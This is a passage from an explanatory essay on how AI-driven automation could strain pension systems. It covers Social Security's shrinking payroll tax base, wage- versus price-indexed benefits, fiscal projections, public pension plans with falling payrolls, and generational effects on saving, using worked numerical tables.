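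Social Security's tax base has already shrunk relative to the economy. Taxable pay fell from about 41% of US GDP in 1983 to 34% in 2025, according to research by AARP, the lobby for older Americans, reported in *Higher payroll taxes could keep Social Security safe until 2059* (Blake, 2026). Had it stayed at 41%, the program would have had another $10.8 trillion in taxes and interest by 2034 and could have paid full benefits until 2059. Rising inequality accounts for a little over two fifths of the drop, because only about 83% of earnings are now below the taxable maximum, compared with the 90% that lawmakers expected in 1983. Most of the rest reflects income moving from pay to business and investment, and from wages to untaxed benefits such as health insurance.

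*AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that the tax base would erode only if labor's share fell dramatically for many years, and that this is highly unlikely because displaced workers find other jobs. This is a fair reply to forecasts of mass unemployment. But the tax base shrank by 7 percentage points of GDP through small yearly losses over four decades in which most displaced workers did find other jobs.

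### Pensions that follow wages or prices

Whether a falling tax base hurts pensioners or workers depends on how the law adjusts pensions from year to year. In a pay-as-you-go system that balances its books each year,

contribution rate = pension ÷ (average wage × workers per pensioner)

Suppose the average wage is 100, the pension is 40 and there are three workers for each pensioner. Workers then pay 13.3% of their wages. The table shows what they would have to pay after automation.

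| What happens | Pensions follow prices | Pensions follow the average wage |
|---|---|---|
| Wages fall by a quarter | 17.8% | 13.3% |
| A quarter of workers lose their jobs | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Both | 23.7% | 17.8% |

When wages fall, pensions linked to prices keep their value and workers bear the whole loss. Pensions linked to wages spread the loss between workers and retirees, but they don't protect the system when jobs disappear, because the average wage includes only people who still have jobs.

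The average wage can even rise as total pay falls. Suppose five workers earn 40 and five earn 80, for an average of 60. If AI replaces four of the lower-paid workers, total pay falls by 27%, from 600 to 440, while the average rises by 22%, to 73. A system that tied pensions to the average wage would raise them by 22% just as it lost more than a quarter of its contributions. Social Security is partly exposed to this because it uses the national average wage to set new retirees' benefits, though it raises them in line with prices afterwards. People who retired before the layoffs would be unaffected, people who retired soon after with a full earnings record would gain, and displaced workers would get less because of their missing years of earnings.

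### What automation does to government budgets

Two sets of estimates from 2026 suggest that automation could improve public finances, mostly by letting pensioners and public services fall behind the rest of the economy.

Dynan and colleagues start from CBO's forecast that US federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in thirty years. In their harshest scenario, AI adds a percentage point to annual productivity growth, 6% of workers lose their jobs permanently, and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth of the population. GDP ends up 35% higher, and the debt 49 points lower than CBO expects, even though the government collects only about 15% of the extra income. If the richest fifth earned part of that income as wages, which the government taxes more heavily, the debt would be 94 points lower.

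Little of this money would reach Social Security, because payroll taxes provide about 91% of its revenue and taxes on profits go to the rest of the government. In the same scenario, with 6% fewer people working at unchanged wages, its revenue would fall from 4.5% of GDP to about 3.1% of the larger GDP. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* reports that, on the trustees' present forecast, revenue will cover 83% of benefits in 2034, when the reserve runs out, and 65% by 2100. With fewer people paying in, it would probably cover less. Congress could transfer money from other taxes, so the problem is more one of law and politics than of resources.

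In the mildest scenario, everybody's income grows in proportion, and debt ends up 39 points lower than CBO expects. About 30 of those points come from non-interest spending growing more slowly than GDP, partly because existing retirees' benefits rise only with prices. Dynan and colleagues doubt that voters would accept such slow spending growth, since Congress has kept many kinds of spending roughly stable relative to GDP for decades. If it did so again, much of the reduction in debt would disappear.

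*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, November 2026) models automation in the 27 EU countries, which on average tax income from labor at 37.0% and income from capital at 19.6%. In its main scenario, machines take over another 5% of private-sector tasks and another 2.5% of those in health care, education and other public services. Output grows by 12%, but the budget deficit widens by nearly 1% of output. Most of the wider deficit comes from lower tax revenue, because labor's share of income falls by about 4.5 points and governments lose 17 cents on each euro that moves from wages to profits. The effect is more than three times as large in Slovakia and Greece, where the gap between the two tax rates is wide, as in the Netherlands and Luxembourg.

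The deficit widens because richer people want more health care and education, which Bastani and colleagues assume governments provide. If governments did not change services, the deficit would shrink by 1.5% of output. But if foreigners financed and owned the new machines, the deficit would widen even with services unchanged, because much of the profit would escape local taxes.

These calculations hold cash pensions at a constant share of output. Bastani and colleagues also test benefits that follow wages or prices, and in every scenario for the EU as a whole the saving on pensions exceeds the rise in the deficit. This is because their numbers imply that average wages rise by only about 2%, while output rises by 12%. A country that spends 12% of its output on wage-linked pensions would then spend about 11%. Those pensioners would be slightly better off in absolute terms but clearly worse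 off relative to shareholders. The scenarios do not include unemployment, which would increase the cost of benefits.

The working paper summarized in Brookings' *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US* finds that a very large productivity gain could cut US deficits from about 6% of GDP to 2%. Longer lives due to medical progress, a shift toward lightly taxed capital income, fewer people in work, higher interest rates and an AI arms race could together reverse more than half of that improvement.

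### Employers' plans with fewer employees

A defined benefit plan has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because it must keep paying its pensioners after its employer stops hiring. Randazzo explains that most US public plans pay off their debts on a schedule that assumes a growing payroll, so a government that uses AI to do the same work with fewer people will have to raise its contribution rate or take longer to pay off the debt.

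Suppose a city owes its pension plan 100 and has a payroll of 50. The trustees want to clear the debt in twenty years, charge 7% interest and expect the payroll to grow by 3% a year. The city then pays 15% of payroll each year, an amount that rises from 7.5 in the first year to 13.2 in the last. If the payroll stays flat, that final payment of 13.2 takes 26% of it, and if the payroll shrinks by 2% a year, the payment takes 39%. If the city instead keeps paying 15% of a flat payroll, it will still owe 79 after twenty years.

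These percentages exaggerate the strain on a city that has replaced clerks with software, because the city no longer pays the clerks' salaries. The plan also owes less to people who leave early. If a pension is worth 1.5% of final pay for each year of service, someone who leaves after twenty years will get 30% of their final pay, instead of the 60% they would get after forty. If the plan does not adjust that amount for inflation, inflation of 2% a year will cut its value by a third in the twenty years before the first payment.

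The danger is greater where payrolls and tax revenue fall together, as in a school district that loses pupils and the state money that comes with them. Automation could add to the danger by cutting residents' incomes. Randazzo says AI could also raise costs by helping pensioners live longer than actuaries assume, or by leaving a staff of highly paid specialists whose pensions may grow faster than contributions.

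### When the young cannot save

Lower wages can also reduce the supply of capital. *Robots Are Us* (2015), by Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Jeffrey Sachs, models an economy in which people earn and save when young and spend their savings when old. Some of them write software. When software becomes longer-lasting, old code accumulates, firms need fewer new programs, and programmers' pay falls. Output booms at first, but the young then save less because they earn less, and each generation inherits fewer machines than the last.

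A simpler version of the same idea shows how output can end up lower than before automation. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 of it to workers, who save a third of their wages. Those savings pay for the next generation's machines, which wear out after one generation. Automation then raises output by 20% with the machines already in place but cuts workers' share of output to 40%. After that, each 1% drop in the number of machines lowers output by about 0.6%.

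| Generation | Output | Wages | Savings of the young | Income of the old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| First | 120 | 48 | 16 | 72 |
| Second | 105 | 42 | 14 | 63 |
| Third | 97 | 39 | 13 | 58 |
| In the long run | 86 | 34 | 11 | 52 |

The return on machines rises with every generation because machines become scarcer. Over thirty years of saving in the long-run economy, a pension fund would earn about 2.7 percentage points a year more than before automation. Old people are better off than their grandparents were, and those already old when automation arrived gain the most. These gains come at the expense of workers' younger years, when they have barely more than half as much to spend as workers used to.

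This outcome depends on who saves. In the table, the old spend everything they have. If the first old generation passed on just 4 of its 72 to the next, investment would stay at 20 and output at 120. In a 2018 model by Andrew Berg, Edward Buffie and Luis-Felipe Zanna, the owners of capital do much of the saving, and automation is very good for growth and very bad for equality. Rich people do save a large part of their income, so a collapse in investment seems the less likely outcome. A country could also attract foreign capital, though its workers would not own it.

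Other critics question whether wages would fall. In Yango's model, better AI raises wages unless it can replace workers far more easily than most estimates suggest, which could happen under full automation. The model also gives firms' dividends to the working generation, so its young people have income that many real workers lack.

Benzell and colleagues thought governments could prevent the decline by moving income between generations and between workers with different skills. They warned that cruder policies, such as forcing companies to open-source all their software, might make things worse.

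### Older shareholders and younger workers

The first generation in the table, with rich pensioners and poorer workers, somewhat resembles the US today. Gioino (2026), in *AI’s entry-level hiring nightmare is another gift to boomers’ retirement plans*, cites a Stanford study that found a 13% fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. The fall was close to 20% among young software developers. Advertisements for entry-level jobs have dropped by nearly 35% since January 2023, according to the data firm Revelio Labs. AI cannot explain the whole drop, because hiring was unusually strong just before that date and interest rates have risen since.

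Baby boomers, a fifth of the population, own 54% of American shares. Seven technology companies produced more than half of the S&P 500's gains in 2025, and the ten largest mutual funds in American workplace accounts hold an average of 38% in technology and communications companies. A technology boom can therefore raise a parent's pension while keeping their child from getting a first job.

Age explains part of this gap between generations, but losing the first years of work does lasting damage to a pension. In the forty-year example at 5%, the first five contributions produce a quarter of the final pot and the last five less than a twentieth. Young people usually earn and save less than they will later, which makes the difference smaller. But for a saver who puts away the same amount each year, starting five years late shrinks the final pot as much as a fall in the return from 5% to 3.8%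 over all forty years.
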